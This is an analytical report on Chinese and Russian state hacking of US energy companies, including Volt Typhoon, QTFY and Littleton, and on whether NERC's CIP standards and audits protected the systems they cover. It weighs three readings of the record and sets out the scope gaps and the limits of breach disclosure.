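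For each operation, the hackers assemble a chain of routers, internet-connected gadgets and business equipment, and connect to the target through it. After breaking in and doing their work, they erase the traces and discard the chain. Zetter reported that the group uses each chain only once and builds a new one even to return to the same target. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, cites Horka's measurements that the group could build a new chain in under two minutes and that a session lasted about four hours on average. The group reserved particular types of device for particular positions in the chain, which suggests planning rather than opportunism.

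The KV takedown worked because KV was a standing network. With Silent Train, the devices in use change from day to day, so a list of suspicious addresses, one of the main things governments and companies share after an intrusion, goes out of date almost immediately.

Black Lotus Labs notified hundreds of victims over the three years. The investigations that followed uncovered four confirmed zero-day campaigns and a likely fifth. The flaws were mostly in software that administrators use to manage many computers or network connections from one place. An intruder who controls it may be able to reach a whole organisation, and sometimes its customers. The group also targeted companies that run IT systems for others.

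Zetter pointed out that officials had been calling Volt Typhoon extremely sophisticated for years while offering little evidence. The Lumen research provides some, and it makes the group look more capable than the Littleton case does. Volt Typhoon evidently has zero-days but did not need them at Littleton, where an unfinished patch, old passwords and a flat network made the hackers' work easy.

### The Chinese operation seized in August 2026

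Two months before the Silent Train research came out, the FBI and the US Department of Justice seized internet domains belonging to another Chinese hacking operation, QTFY. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a company in Nanjing ran the operation and sold its services to customers that included the Chinese army and the Ministry of State Security. Its two main tools were QScan, which searched the internet for vulnerable systems, and QTRouter, which disguised where the hackers' traffic came from.

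In 2024 QTFY used QScan to scan power and telecommunications firms for a flaw in a Check Point security product. Cybersecurity Dive also reported thefts of data from more than 300 organisations around the world, but the victims it describes are financial firms, universities and defence contractors. A scan only looks for vulnerable systems, and the reports do not establish that QTFY went on to break into a power company.

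The evidence is firmer for the Department of Energy. In September 2024 the group used zero-days to break into the networks of three of the department's national laboratories, according to Kapko's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (2026). The laboratories do research and do not supply electricity to the public.

Neither Kapko nor Cybersecurity Dive reports any link between QTFY and Volt Typhoon. Black Lotus Labs, which tracked both, distinguished Silent Train from conventional relay networks and cited its work on QTFY as an example of the conventional kind. The aims also seem to differ. Damon Rouse, an engineer at Black Lotus Labs, called QTFY "a classic espionage campaign" and had seen no destructive component. A link could still exist, because American officials also described QTFY's collaborations with other state-sponsored groups. But on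 present evidence, QTFY's scans of power companies should not count as part of Volt Typhoon's prepositioning.

### Electric utilities among the victims

Officials usually describe Volt Typhoon's victims as "critical infrastructure" or "the energy sector", terms that cover far more than electricity. The energy sector includes oil and gas, for instance, and the Chinese targets that CBS News lists include 13 gas pipeline operators. In the 2024 advisory, the agencies confirmed break-ins to the office networks of multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. They did not publish a count of electric utilities.

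The figure of 200 victims is similarly vague. Lawler told the trade group that 200 infrastructure organisations were affected, but Boston 25 News quoted him as saying 200 utilities. Even if 200 utilities is right, some of them may supply only water. Lumen sent hundreds of notifications, but it did not say how many went to energy companies, and Horka warned against treating the notifications as a complete count. Officials don't have a total either. They told Defense One in 2024 that they could not measure how far the group had spread because they were still chasing it.

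A few reports concern electricity specifically. *Chinese hackers targeted Texas power grid, Hawaii water utility, other critical infrastructure* (Huber, December 2023) lists the Texas grid among the recent targets of Chinese state hackers, though a targeted system was not necessarily breached. Robert Lee, the Dragos chief executive who had played down talk of blackouts in the Russian case, took Volt Typhoon's interest in power companies seriously. He called electricity generation and distribution "very strategic targets" and said the hackers were not choosing at random, according to Fortune (2024).

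Dragos has also given the most specific evidence of theft. It told SecurityWeek that in many cases besides Littleton it had seen Volt Typhoon take digital mapping data showing the layout of energy systems, but it has not named the other companies. In 2026 its researchers described a second group, Sylvanite, that broke into utilities and then handed the access to Volt Typhoon, The Record reported. Dragos has a commercial interest because it sells protection against such attacks, but it also works inside utilities' networks and sees things that outsiders cannot.

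*China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published the same day as Lumen's research, cited sources who said that Energy Department facilities and utilities had also been affected. "Affected" could mean anything from a failed attempt to a long-term foothold, and "utilities" could mean water as well as power. The claim fits Lumen's findings but adds little that anyone can check. There is no sign that the Energy Department facilities are the three laboratories QTFY entered.

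Ball (2025), who heads the electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information, told a House committee in December 2025 that nobody had attributed any loss of electricity supply to a cyberattack. Utility Dive reported that Zach Tudor of the Idaho National Laboratory told the same hearing that China had embedded itself in energy, communications and water systems to prepare for destructive attacks during a conflict over Taiwan. Both statements can be true, since a group preparing for a later attack has reason to avoid causing outages before then.

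Dragos doubts that all of these footholds will ever be found. Many utilities are as small as Littleton, and few will get a call from the FBI. In 2026, Dragos assessed that part of the country's infrastructure "is currently compromised and will remain compromised" if nothing changes.

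## Three readings of the intrusions

People who have followed these intrusions closely draw different conclusions about mandatory, audited standards. Critics of the regulators point out that state hackers got into the industry anyway. Regulators and utilities reply that the hackers have never turned off anyone's power. A third possibility is that too much is secret or unmeasured for anyone to know how much the standards helped. Several people quoted below would accept parts of more than one argument.

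### Audits do not keep determined states out

The pessimistic reading is that audits are not enough to keep states out, so a clean audit is poor evidence that a company can resist one. Auditors have checked utilities against mandatory cybersecurity standards since 2009, and Russian and Chinese hackers still broke into American energy companies in the years that followed. Some kept their access for months or years, and outsiders often noticed them before the victims did.

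The Congressional Research Service observed in June 2015 that malware had perhaps not disrupted the grid significantly, but that intrusions "still have been possible even with mandatory standards in place". Its examples of such malware included Havex, which the Russian group had hidden in a supplier's software. It also cited a DHS team's count of 257 reported cyber incidents across American infrastructure in 2013, up from 140 in 2011. More than half of the 2013 incidents involved energy, mostly electricity.

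A rising count may partly reflect companies looking harder. The Service's judgement also predates the Russian emails of 2017 and everything known about Volt Typhoon. A new version of the standards, which the Service thought paid more attention to security and less to compliance alone, had not yet taken effect. Its remark shows that intrusions happened under the early standards, but not that there would have been just as many without them.

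In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the CIP standards with a voluntary cybersecurity framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The standards fully addressed only one of the 12 categories in GAO's summary, which concerns who can log in and what they can reach. They addressed nine others to varying degrees and did not address the remaining two, including an organisation's overall strategy for managing risk.

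GAO also criticised the threshold above which the full set of requirements applies. FERC had approved the threshold based on an analysis that did not consider a coordinated attack on many scattered sites, each of which might fall below it.

FERC agreed with GAO's recommendations on both points, and GAO has since closed them as implemented. FERC ordered NERC to require monitoring inside networks. In March 2026, six and a half years after GAO's report, FERC approved the extra controls for low-impact systems, which include authenticating remote users and detecting malicious communications. GAO had also asked the Department of Energy for a full plan for the grid's cybersecurity, but in March 2026 the department still had no date for issuing one. GAO criticized particular gaps and how slowly the government closes them, but it did not conclude that audited standards are useless against states.

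Michael Mabee, a private citizen who researches grid security, was a harsher critic. In *Complaint* (Mabee, 2020), he asked FERC to order changes to the standards. He objected that the supply chain risk standard applies only to high-impact and medium-impact systems, and he wanted it to cover all equipment on the high-voltage grid. He also wanted all the standards to match the NIST framework. Mabee noted that Congressman James Langevin had already complained in 2008 that NERC's proposed standards were inadequate.

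Mabee quoted a count by George Cotter, a cybersecurity expert, to show how much the rules leave out. Of 16,412 transmission substations, only 1,374 met the voltage threshold for the standards, and utilities considered just 550 of those critical to reliability. Mabee also quoted a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* report that Russian hackers had reached the utilities through small contractors. Some experts told the newspaper that the hackers had breached two dozen or more utilities.

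Cotter's figures are less damning than they look, because substations below the threshold still have to follow the low-impact rules, and a simple count gives a minor rural substation the same weight as one that supplies a city. But the figures still support Mabee's point that the full requirements apply to a small minority of sites.

FERC denied two of Mabee's complaints in 2020. Its first *Order Denying Complaint* (2020), issued in June, rejected an earlier complaint about physical security. Its second *Order Denying Complaint* (2020), issued in October, dismissed his cybersecurity requests as "unsupported or premature". NERC was already revising the rules for low-impact systems, and FERC had recently opened an inquiry into how the standards differed from the NIST framework.

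FERC also corrected Mabee's claim that companies have discretion to decide which systems are low impact. The standards set fixed thresholds, and a system is low impact only if it meets none of them. FERC described the rules correctly, but utilities apply the thresholds themselves, and FERC's auditors later found that some had applied them wrongly.

Mabee gave a less charitable explanation for the June decision in Secure the Grid's *FERC Denies Grid Physical Security Complaint, BUT…*, writing that FERC had dismissed his complaint on a technicality because its commissioners were unwilling "to buck the industry". FERC later decided to strengthen the low-impact rules, which counts somewhat against that charge, though the decision took more than five years.

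The claim that outsiders usually find the intruders rests on only a few cases. The FBI alerted Littleton, which was not subject to the CIP standards. According to ASIS International, an association for security professionals, a monitoring programme called CRISP discovered the Russian infiltration of the grid. Utilities that join CRISP put sensors on their networks, and a national laboratory analyses the traffic for signs of hackers. In *Testimony of Michael Ball* (2025), Ball said that CRISP began reporting on Volt Typhoon in October 2022, seven months before Microsoft's public disclosure.

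None of these accounts credits an audit, or a control that the standards require, with finding the hackers. But utilities choose to join CRISP and help run it, so the industry can fairly claim some credit for CRISP's discoveries.

The federal government seems to share some of the critics' pessimism about prevention. In June 2026, Nick Andersen, the acting head of CISA, said that major disruptions to critical infrastructure are inevitable (Geller, 2026, *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*). Government strategy has moved in recent years from preventing attacks towards recovering from them. But this pessimism is about infrastructure in general, much of which has no mandatory cybersecurity standards.

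Most of the critics think the rules cover too little and want more regulation. GAO recommended fuller standards, and Mabee wanted one standard to have no exceptions, which makes sense only if the rules do some good. Many of the known intrusions happened where the full requirements did not apply, so they support this criticism more than the stronger claim that a checklist will never stop a patient intelligence service, however many systems it covers.

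### The standards held where they applied

NERC and the utilities judge the standards by whether the grid keeps running, which is the purpose Congress gave them. State hackers have been trying to get into American energy companies for more than a decade, and no customer has lost power as a result. Their known points of entry were mostly offices and very small sites, which the full requirements don't cover. FERC's auditors have found that most of the procedures they examine meet the rules. On this reading, the standards succeeded by protecting the systems that matter most.

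During the alarm in July 2018 about Russian hackers in control rooms, DHS spokesperson Lesley Fulop said that the hackers had reached only a very small generator. She also told POWER that the industry had invested heavily in defending itself against states and that "this investment is working". She was talking about the industry's spending in general and did not mention the CIP standards.

Regulators and trade groups had offered similar reassurance in March, when the government first blamed Russia. *U.S. says Russian hack did not compromise power grid, plants* (Daly, 2018) quoted several of them. FERC said the campaign had no operational effect on interstate electricity transmission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said the campaign had affected corporate networks at some of the country's 99 licensed nuclear plants, but no safety, security or emergency functions. The Edison Electric Institute,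 which represents investor-owned utilities, said there had been no operational impact. It repeated this after the *Wall Street Journal*'s report in July, according to Daily Energy Insider's *No operational impacts to energy grid despite reports, EEI says*.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, a lobbying group, went further, telling Daly that the campaign had shown that American nuclear plants "can withstand a nation-state sponsored attack". That overstates the evidence, since the best-documented case, Wolf Creek, did not test the plant's control systems. Even a successful defence there would be weak evidence of how well the CIP standards work, because nuclear plants follow a separate rule.

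NERC's leaders have repeated the point about outages for years. Robb (2019), then NERC's chief executive, told a Senate committee in *Testimony of James B Robb* that no loss of electricity supply in North America was attributable to a cyberattack. Ball, a senior vice president at NERC, could still say the same almost seven years later. The later statement is more impressive because Volt Typhoon had also targeted the industry by then.

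The evidence that utilities generally follow the rules comes from FERC's audits. FERC reported after its fiscal 2021 audits that most of the procedures it examined met the mandatory requirements, and it said much the same in 2024 and 2025. This supports the industry's case, because a standard that companies ignored could not have protected them.

But the same reports contain less favourable findings. In 2025, FERC advised utilities to check the work of outside firms that handle their compliance duties and to consider the compliance risks of cloud services. Some companies were still leaving out small generators when they rated their control centres, although FERC had published a lesson on that rule in 2017.

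The industry's own representatives say that the standards are only part of what keeps utilities secure. Robb called them "a foundation for security practices" and said that security "cannot be achieved through standards alone". Artz (2025), in *Testimony of Sharla B. Artz*, made the same point on behalf of the Edison Electric Institute and Xcel Energy, a large utility where she is a vice president. She said that the standards and various voluntary schemes provide "a baseline level of security", but that "regulations alone are insufficient". She described compliance as one part of a defence that also includes cooperation with government and recovery planning. Utilities also assess their own security culture every year, for example, and invite specialists from other companies to review their work.

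This is more plausible than crediting the standards alone, but it makes their contribution harder to identify. If the grid has escaped serious harm, the reason might be the CIP rules, CRISP's warnings, some other voluntary measure, or the hackers' decision to wait. Artz acknowledged that Volt Typhoon had compromised several infrastructure providers and intended to disrupt their operations. FERC commissioner Chatterjee (2018), in *Commissioner Neil Chatterjee Statement*, was similarly guarded about the Russian campaign. He was thankful that none of the intrusions had caused an outage but saw an "unsettling uptick" in attempts to undermine American infrastructure.

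Both sides can also use the limited reach of the rules to support their case. Sobczak and Behr noted that the FERC and NERC rules apply only to large power utilities and leave out smaller companies that Russian hackers had shown an interest in. The industry can argue that a break-in at a small company therefore does not count against the standards. Mabee would reply that the hackers went where the rules were weakest, and that the regulators were responsible for that gap.

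### The record cannot tell

To test whether the standards keep state hackers out, a researcher would want to compare breaches at utilities that complied with breaches at utilities that did not. Suppose hackers breached 24 utilities, in line with the estimate Mabee quoted. If 20 of those had neglected a required control, and few of the other utilities had, the standards would look effective. If the 24 had audit records much like those of the other utilities, compliance would seem to have made little difference.

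Nobody has published such a comparison, and outsiders could not make one. The government has not named most of the victims, and FERC does not name the "several" companies it audited in 2025. Regional entities audit many more companies, but outsiders cannot match a company's audit history to a break-in without the victims' names.

On this argument, the absence of blackouts doesn't show how well the standards work either, because hackers preparing for a war would leave the power on until it starts.

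Officials have supplied much of the evidence for this view, usually without drawing the conclusion. In July 2018, DHS officials warned that some companies might still not know they had been hacked, because the hackers had logged in with real employees' credentials, Daily Energy Insider reported. FERC was also concerned about how little it knew of attempted intrusions. That same month, according to POWER, it gave NERC six months to broaden the standards so that companies must report incidents that could harm the grid. Most of the known Russian activity inside American energy companies had taken place by then.

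The regulators also had incomplete knowledge of the utilities' equipment. At the 2019 Senate hearing, Senator Angus King asked Robb whether any utilities used products from the Russian company Kaspersky or the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Robb said that none did to his knowledge, but admitted that he did not believe NERC had surveyed them. Mabee quoted the exchange as proof that NERC lacked urgency, but it illustrates at least as well how little the regulator had measured.

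Estimates of the potential damage are weak too. GAO found in 2019 that federal assessments indicated cyberattacks could cause widespread outages, but the scale of those outages was uncertain. One Department of Energy assessment used a model of only part of the grid as it existed around 1980.

Some of the secrecy is deliberate. Artz urged policymakers to keep detailed operational data and security protocols confidential because publishing them could help an attacker. That concern is reasonable, but confidentiality means the public must take the industry's account of its own security largely on trust. Regulators could publish anonymous totals, such as how many breached companies had recent violations, at much less risk.

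There is a strong case for agnosticism about how many break-ins the standards have prevented. But a well-documented intrusion can still show how a defence failed, even if it can't show how often such defences succeed. At Littleton, for example, an unfinished patch and a flat network helped the hackers.

Patrick Miller testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress (*Written Testimony of Patrick C. Miller*, 2025). He contributed to the original CIP standards and was the first auditor in the country with delegated federal authority to enforce them. He now runs a consulting firm that specialises in critical infrastructure security. He didn't try to estimate how many intrusions the standards had prevented, and his testimony doesn't fit neatly into any of the three positions.

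Miller largely agreed with the critics on coverage. He said the standards apply only to larger generation and transmission assets, while new risks are appearing elsewhere, such as in devices at the edge of the network, equipment that vendors control, and companies that combine the output of many small energy sources. No single body has the authority to bring many of these technologies under one set of security rules, and he thought new regulation might be necessary. He added that hackers often compromise small organisations first and use them to reach bigger ones.

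Like the industry, Miller called the existing standards a baseline and a foundation, but he said they needed "enhancement, modernization, and continued enforcement". He also attributed the grid's weakness to causes that an auditor cannot easily fix. Some devices stay in service for decades and run outdated software, and replacing them is difficult or expensive. The rules on how utilities pay for security improvements are complex and uneven.

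Miller's first recommendation to Congress included a requirement for "cyber-informed engineering", at least for systems with foreign-made digital components. This means designing equipment to limit the damage after a hacker has taken over the computers, for instance by adding fail-safes and letting staff operate it by hand. As a consultant, Miller may benefit from new requirements, but the recommendation is notable coming from a former auditor because it assumes that some hackers will get in.

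### Where the readings part

The industry's argument depends heavily on whether hackers entered any covered systems. A confirmed entry into a covered system at a compliant utility would refute the claim that the standards held where they applied. If no such entry occurred, critics could still object that the rules cover too few systems, but they could not say that the full requirements had failed. An agnostic would doubt that anyone outside the government could know, since officials rarely disclose which systems the hackers reached.

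People also disagree about whether the required controls suit the hackers' methods. In 2019, Robb expected attackers to keep stealing passwords, exploiting trusted business partners, targeting devices at the edge of networks, and using tools already present on their victims' computers. The Russian and Chinese groups have done all of this. Also in 2019, GAO gave the standards its top rating in only one category, control over who can log in, which bears directly on stolen passwords. A defender of the standards could cite this as evidence that they address the right problem, though a critic could answer that someone who logs in with a stolen password looks like an authorised employee.

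Finally, the lesson for other industries depends on what they are trying to protect. By the measure that NERC and the utilities use, a hacker who copies passwords and network diagrams but leaves the power on has not defeated the standards. For a company mainly concerned with theft, such as an AI developer guarding its model weights, a quiet intrusion of that kind could be exactly what its security is meant to prevent. The utilities also have problems that other industries may not share, including decades-old equipment and small companies with few security staff. Anyone who generalises from their failures has to show that the limits of auditing were to blame, rather than these problems. The absence of blackouts is reassuring for other industries only if whatever protected the grid would also prevent the theft of information.

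## Whether the attackers reached systems under the strictest rules

There is no public evidence that Russian or Chinese hackers have entered a covered system, one with a high or medium impact rating. That fits the industry's claim that the standards worked where they applied. But for most of the energy companies that Volt Typhoon entered, outsiders don't know which systems the hackers reached or which rules applied to those systems.

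### Sorting the intrusions by rule

Neither the companies nor the government have published impact ratings for the breached systems, so the categories below are inferences.

| Intrusion | System reached | Rule that applied | Likely impact category | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed US power plant, 2013–2014 | A control-system device | Early CIP standards, but only if the owner had classed the device as critical | Not known | Low |
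| Westar Energy, April 2017 | Computers that contacted an attackers' server; no alleged entry | Probably none | Probably none | Medium |
| Two renewable energy companies, April–June 2017 | Public websites | None | None | High |
| Wolf Creek, May 2017 | Business network | No CIP standard, and probably not the nuclear rule | None | High for CIP, medium for the nuclear rule |
| "Very small generation asset", disclosed in 2018 | Control system | Low-impact CIP rules, or none if the site was too small | Low or none | Fairly high |
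| Littleton, 2023 | A network carrying both office and control traffic | Probably none; status in NERC's registry not known | Probably none | Fairly high |
| Unnamed Volt Typhoon victim, disclosed in 2024 | Control system | Not known | Not known | Not applicable |
| Other unnamed energy victims, 2023–2026 | Business networks in some cases, otherwise not known | Not known | Not known | Not applicable |

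The power plant device and the small generation asset come from different phases of the Russian campaign, and no evidence shows that they belonged to the same site. The device also predates the current high, medium and low categories. FERC approved these in 2013, according to the Federal Register, but they had not taken effect by mid-2015. Under the first versions of the standards, each utility used its own method to decide which assets were critical, and all others were exempt. Tampered software from a supplier could therefore have reached a power plant device to which no CIP requirement applied. That depends on how the owner had classified the device, which prosecutors do not disclose.

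Prosecutors list Westar among the hackers' victims and targets. They allege that the hackers researched the company, stole logins that people there used on a nuclear consultancy's website, and sent malicious emails to 19 Westar accounts in May 2017. They do not allege that anyone entered its network. Westar's computers contacted the attackers' server on April 4, 2017, because of a website that the hackers had altered. The US Department of Justice dates the tampering at the two renewable energy companies to after that contact, about April 7 and June 5. Of the sites known to have been altered, that leaves four as the possible source, all run by an Illinois publisher for engineers. People usually read trade publications on office computers, which the CIP standards do not generally cover.

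The small generation asset was almost certainly not under the strictest rules, since a plant's control system normally has to affect at least 1,500 megawatts of generation to be rated medium-impact. If the asset was one or two wind turbines, it may have been too small for any of NERC's rules to apply.

The Littleton utility is not part of the high-voltage grid, but it may still appear in the compliance registry, NERC's public list of companies that must follow its standards. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) includes "certain distribution providers" among the companies affected by the CIP standards. Even if Littleton was registered, its systems would probably have rated low, since it runs no power plants and serves two small towns.

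The dispute over how far the hackers got at Littleton does not change this classification. *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes nearly a year of access to the control network. If that is right, the hackers reached a working control system, but probably not one subject to the full requirements.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns Volt Typhoon's unnamed victims. Dragos' *Electric Sector Cybersecurity* (2025), a one-page overview, lists "disrupts operator visibility" among the effects of the group's activity against American electric utilities. A confirmed case would be important because operators who lose sight of their equipment have a problem in their control systems. The overview gives no date or company for the claim, which doesn't fit easily with other accounts that the group mostly watches and waits.

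The small generator and Littleton are the only cases in which hackers reached, or may have reached, a control system whose status outsiders can judge. Neither system was likely to be covered, but two cases are little evidence that covered systems are harder to enter. If, for illustration, 10% of control systems were covered and these were no harder to enter than the rest, hackers who picked two systems at random would have an 81% chance of missing the covered ones both times.

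The public cases may also be unrepresentative. DHS described the small generator to calm fears of a blackout. Officials might have said less about a large plant, because the details would have caused alarm and could have helped other attackers. If so, the public record is more likely to include breaches of minor systems than breaches of covered ones.

### The case for excluding out-of-scope breaches

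Neither Littleton's network nor Wolf Creek's business network had to meet the full CIP requirements, so the break-ins there are not evidence that those requirements are weak.

Regulators also had reasons for limiting the requirements. For NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022), a team from NERC, FERC and industry associations considered whether too many systems were in the low-impact category and decided to keep the criteria. The team argued that engineers design the grid to survive the loss of any single part, and that a power line tripped by a hacker does no more harm than one tripped by lightning.

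The switch to the present categories brought millions of devices under some form of CIP rule. Utilities must protect higher-rated systems individually, and for some requirements, such as installing security patches, they must deal with each device separately. NERC also feared that extending these requirements to every small substation would draw staff and money away from the systems that matter most.

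The threshold can also improve security at sites that end up below it. NERC gives the example of a plant with two 800-megawatt units on one control network. An intruder there might shut down 1,600 megawatts, more than the average reserve grid operators keep for a sudden loss, so the control system is rated medium. Many companies that found such arrangements divided their networks so that no single system could affect both units.

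Dividing the network limits what an intruder can do from one position. But both new systems will usually rate low, so they no longer have to meet the full requirements. An attacker who broke into both could still shut down 1,600 megawatts.

Excluding out-of-scope breaches also weakens the industry's own case, because it removes almost every well-documented intrusion from the test. The standards are then not known to have failed against these attackers, but there is also no documented case of them keeping the attackers out of a covered system.

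### Why scope still counts

The scope defence, that the attackers did not reach systems under the strictest rules, addresses only whether those rules work where they apply. NERC and FERC decide which systems the rules cover, so anyone judging the standards and audits as a whole has to judge those decisions as well.

NERC reversed a decision about scope after an attack. In May 2020 its board adopted new criteria for some transmission control centres, which would put those below a certain threshold in the low category. That December, a security company revealed that attackers had compromised Orion, SolarWinds' widely used network management program. The board withdrew the new criteria in February 2021. In a resolution reproduced in NERC's review, it said that recent events called for "additional caution" about letting more companies use the low category.

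Some systems may also be in the wrong category. *FERC emphasizes cyber impact rating compliance* (Beard, 2025) quotes FERC's auditors as calling categorisation part of "the foundation of the Reliability Standards". Auditors found small generators missing from some companies' calculations, and an earlier FERC staff report, covered by Utility Dive, found that some companies were not properly categorising systems associated with the transmission network. If hackers entered a system that was rated low by mistake, the strict rules would still have applied to it. The company would have broken them, and any auditor who had accepted the rating would have missed the violation.

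#### Routes into covered systems

Hackers can use a network outside the rules to approach one the rules cover. The Russian group read control-system documents on business networks and hid malware in a supplier's software. Orion exposed companies similarly because it needs extensive access to the networks it manages, sometimes including those that run equipment. NERC pointed out that a utility that did not use Orion could still be at risk through a supplier that did.

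Attackers could also start by compromising a low-impact system. FERC said the controls it approved in March 2026 should help stop them from using such a system to "pivot" to a medium-impact or high-impact one. Michael Ravnitzky, commenting as an individual, objected that the proposal contained no explicit requirement on movement between systems. He wanted FERC to require barriers within networks or equivalent protection. FERC approved the standard without his changes, saying the new controls and NERC's continuing work would address some of the risk.

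To breach a covered system, a hacker in an office network or a small substation still has to get through that system's own perimeter, and the full requirements exist partly to prevent this. In the known intrusions, state hackers have gained positions from which they could try. There is no evidence that they got through in the cases that outsiders can classify.

#### Many small sites at once

Each system is considered on its own when it is rated low. Four power plants of 400 megawatts each may all rate low, but an attacker who shut down all four would remove 1,600 megawatts. The 2022 review team called this a coordinated attack and treated it as the main danger from low-impact systems. Data NERC had collected from utilities suggested that losing one such site would generally be a local problem, but that an attacker who controlled many could disturb an entire interconnection.

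A group prepositioning for such an attack can break into one site this year and another next year, keep its access to both, and act against them together when a war begins. The analogy with lightning fails here because lightning strikes can't be held back and timed to hit together.

The team ranked the ways in which hackers might carry out a coordinated attack, taking account of how easy, harmful and probable each one was. It put unauthorised remote access and malicious software at the top. Attacks through suppliers came in the middle, along with a single person misusing physical access. It then compared each method with the existing rules for low-impact systems and found five gaps:

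| Gap in the low-impact rules | Priority |
|---|---|
| No requirement to authenticate remote users | High |
| No general requirement to detect malicious communications | High |
| Communications over public networks often unprotected | Medium |
| No evaluation of security risks when buying equipment | Medium |
| Unauthorised physical access may go undetected | Low |

NERC commented that the cost of fixing the first gap "could be low, and the ease of compromise is high". This weakens the argument based on scarce resources. The burden of treating every small site like a major control centre may justify a separate category, but it does not explain why its rules lacked an inexpensive protection against one of the most serious threats.

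The team recommended new requirements for authenticating remote users, protecting their login details in transit and detecting malicious communications. It proposed only voluntary guidance for purchasing risks, because mandatory evaluations for all low-impact systems would be expensive. Eight of its 15 listed members represented utility associations, and utilities would have paid for any mass reclassification. The team's decision to keep the criteria therefore calls for some caution, although the team also included two people from FERC, and its engineering argument does not depend on who made it.

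NERC submitted the new requirements to FERC in December 2024, more than two years after the review, and FERC approved them 15 months later. FERC estimated that each of the 406 small companies affected would spend about $34,000, including almost $15,000 on paperwork over three years.

Tammer Haddad, another individual commenter, thought the requirements were too weak. He cited Volt Typhoon as evidence that intruders can persist if companies detect them but do not respond, and he wanted rules on response and more help for small utilities. FERC replied that companies already need incident response plans for low-impact systems. A plan does not by itself set a deadline for removing an intruder, which Ravnitzky had also requested. FERC left the question of a deadline to future guidance from NERC.

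### A shrinking share of the grid

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap*, published in January 2026, looked more broadly at whether the standards were keeping up with new threats. It found that most operational technology (control systems and related equipment) now lies outside the high and medium categories. The protections for those categories cover a smaller share of the grid's assets than they did a decade ago, and that share is still falling.

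One reason is that many new sources of power are wind farms, solar farms and batteries, which are often too small to reach the medium category. Large plants are also closing, and *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a presentation by a NERC manager, lists these retirements as part of the changing risk. NERC has begun to register smaller wind, solar and battery sites that it had not previously regulated, but registration alone does not bring them under the full requirements.

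Outside companies often monitor, maintain or control these sites remotely. NERC found that a large share of generation, and perhaps nearly all new generation, allows remote access, in some cases by companies not registered with NERC. An attacker who broke into one such company, which the standards do not bind directly, might reach many small sites at once.

Communications between sites are another gap. Utilities often send measurements and commands through telephone companies' networks, using old protocols that may have no encryption. The CIP-012 standard covers links between control centres but not those from a control centre to a power plant or substation. NERC considered this gap more urgent after Salt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking campaign against telecommunications companies.

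Soo Jin Kim, a vice president of NERC, which writes the standards, acknowledged that the industry's operating environment was "evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development", according to the American Public Power Association. NERC also believes that the grid increasingly depends on equipment outside the strict rules. This does not mean that most of the grid's power is unprotected, because one high-impact control centre may matter more than hundreds of small sites.

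The roadmap's evidence rests partly on judgement. NERC and the regional entities began with 34 risks, surveyed the industry, and scored a shorter list of 22. Buchanan reported 88 responses, 43 of which showed signs of fatigue with the number of risks. Respondents ranked supply chains first, weak security at low-impact sites 12th, and operators not registered with NERC 21st, last in the published ranking. The roadmap still gives considerable attention to both low-impact sites and unregistered operators.

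NERC cautioned that its scores were only a rough guide to high, medium and low risk. Because it often lacked objective data on how thoroughly companies had put security controls in place, it still had to rely partly on professional judgement after almost 17 years of audits.

The roadmap recommends requiring multi-factor authentication (proof of identity beyond a password) for remote access to low-impact systems. It also recommends protecting communications over public networks more widely and speeding up work on rules for cloud services. According to Buchanan, by July 2026 teams had started on the first two recommendations, and the cloud project had a draft out for comment. NERC planned to begin two slower projects in the third quarter, one on basic security practices across the grid and the other on smaller wind, solar and battery sites.

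These projects may eventually raise the minimum requirements for low-impact systems. Until they do, the scope defence will apply to a growing share of the equipment hackers might break into. A regulator could truthfully say the full requirements had not failed, even after a serious attack on many small sites.

### What the lack of a known breach shows

Nobody has publicly reported a breach of a covered system. How reassuring that is depends on how likely such a breach would be to become public. Someone would have to detect it, and someone who knew about it would have to disclose it.

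If, to use invented figures, companies or investigators detect 30% of breaches and 30% of detected breaches are disclosed, any one breach has a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) of becoming public. If hackers have breached one covered system, the probability that the breach has not become public is 0.91. If they have breached ten, and the chances of discovery are independent, the probability that none has become public is 0.91¹⁰, or about 0.39.

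If there have been no breaches, silence is certain, leaving aside false reports. Silence is therefore about 1.1 times as likely with no breaches as with one, and about 2.6 times as likely as with ten. Someone who began by thinking no breaches and ten breaches equally likely should now put the chance of no breaches at 72%. If the alternative were a single breach, that chance should rise only from 50% to 52%.

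Silence is therefore modest evidence against a large number of breaches and almost no evidence against one. The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as these further invented cases show:

| Assumptions | Chance that one breach becomes public | Chance of silence after ten breaches | Factor favouring "no breaches" over ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% detected, 30% of those disclosed | 9% | 0.39 | 2.6 |
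| 80% detected, 50% of those disclosed | 40% | 0.006 | About 165 |
| 10% detected, 10% of those disclosed | 1% | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 30% detected, 30% disclosed, and a third of disclosures show that the system was covered | 3% | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| 30% detected, 30% disclosed, but all ten breaches come to light together or not at all | 9% | 0.91 | 1.1 |

If breaches were reliably detected and frequently disclosed, a lack of reported breaches would be strong evidence that hackers had not breached ten covered systems. Conditions for detection and disclosure were probably worse than that in recent years. NERC's *Internal Network Security Monitoring Feasibility Study Report* (2024) compared monitoring inside a network to security staff watching cameras in the hallways of a secure building. The CIP standards did not require such monitoring at the time, though some utilities may have installed it voluntarily.

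A future absence of reported intrusions may be more informative because the CIP-015-1 standard requires internal monitoring, according to FERC's *Final Rule RM24-7 supporting statement*. The requirement covers all high-impact systems, but only those medium-impact systems that outside networks can reach through ordinary network protocols.

Disclosure is also limited, and even a named company may not reveal the rating of the system involved. There are security reasons for withholding such information. NERC, for example, removed details about the location of grid systems from the public version of its study because they could help someone plan an attack. Volt Typhoon could therefore have breached covered systems at some of its unnamed victims without the public learning that the full requirements applied. The fourth row of the table is closer to this situation than the first.

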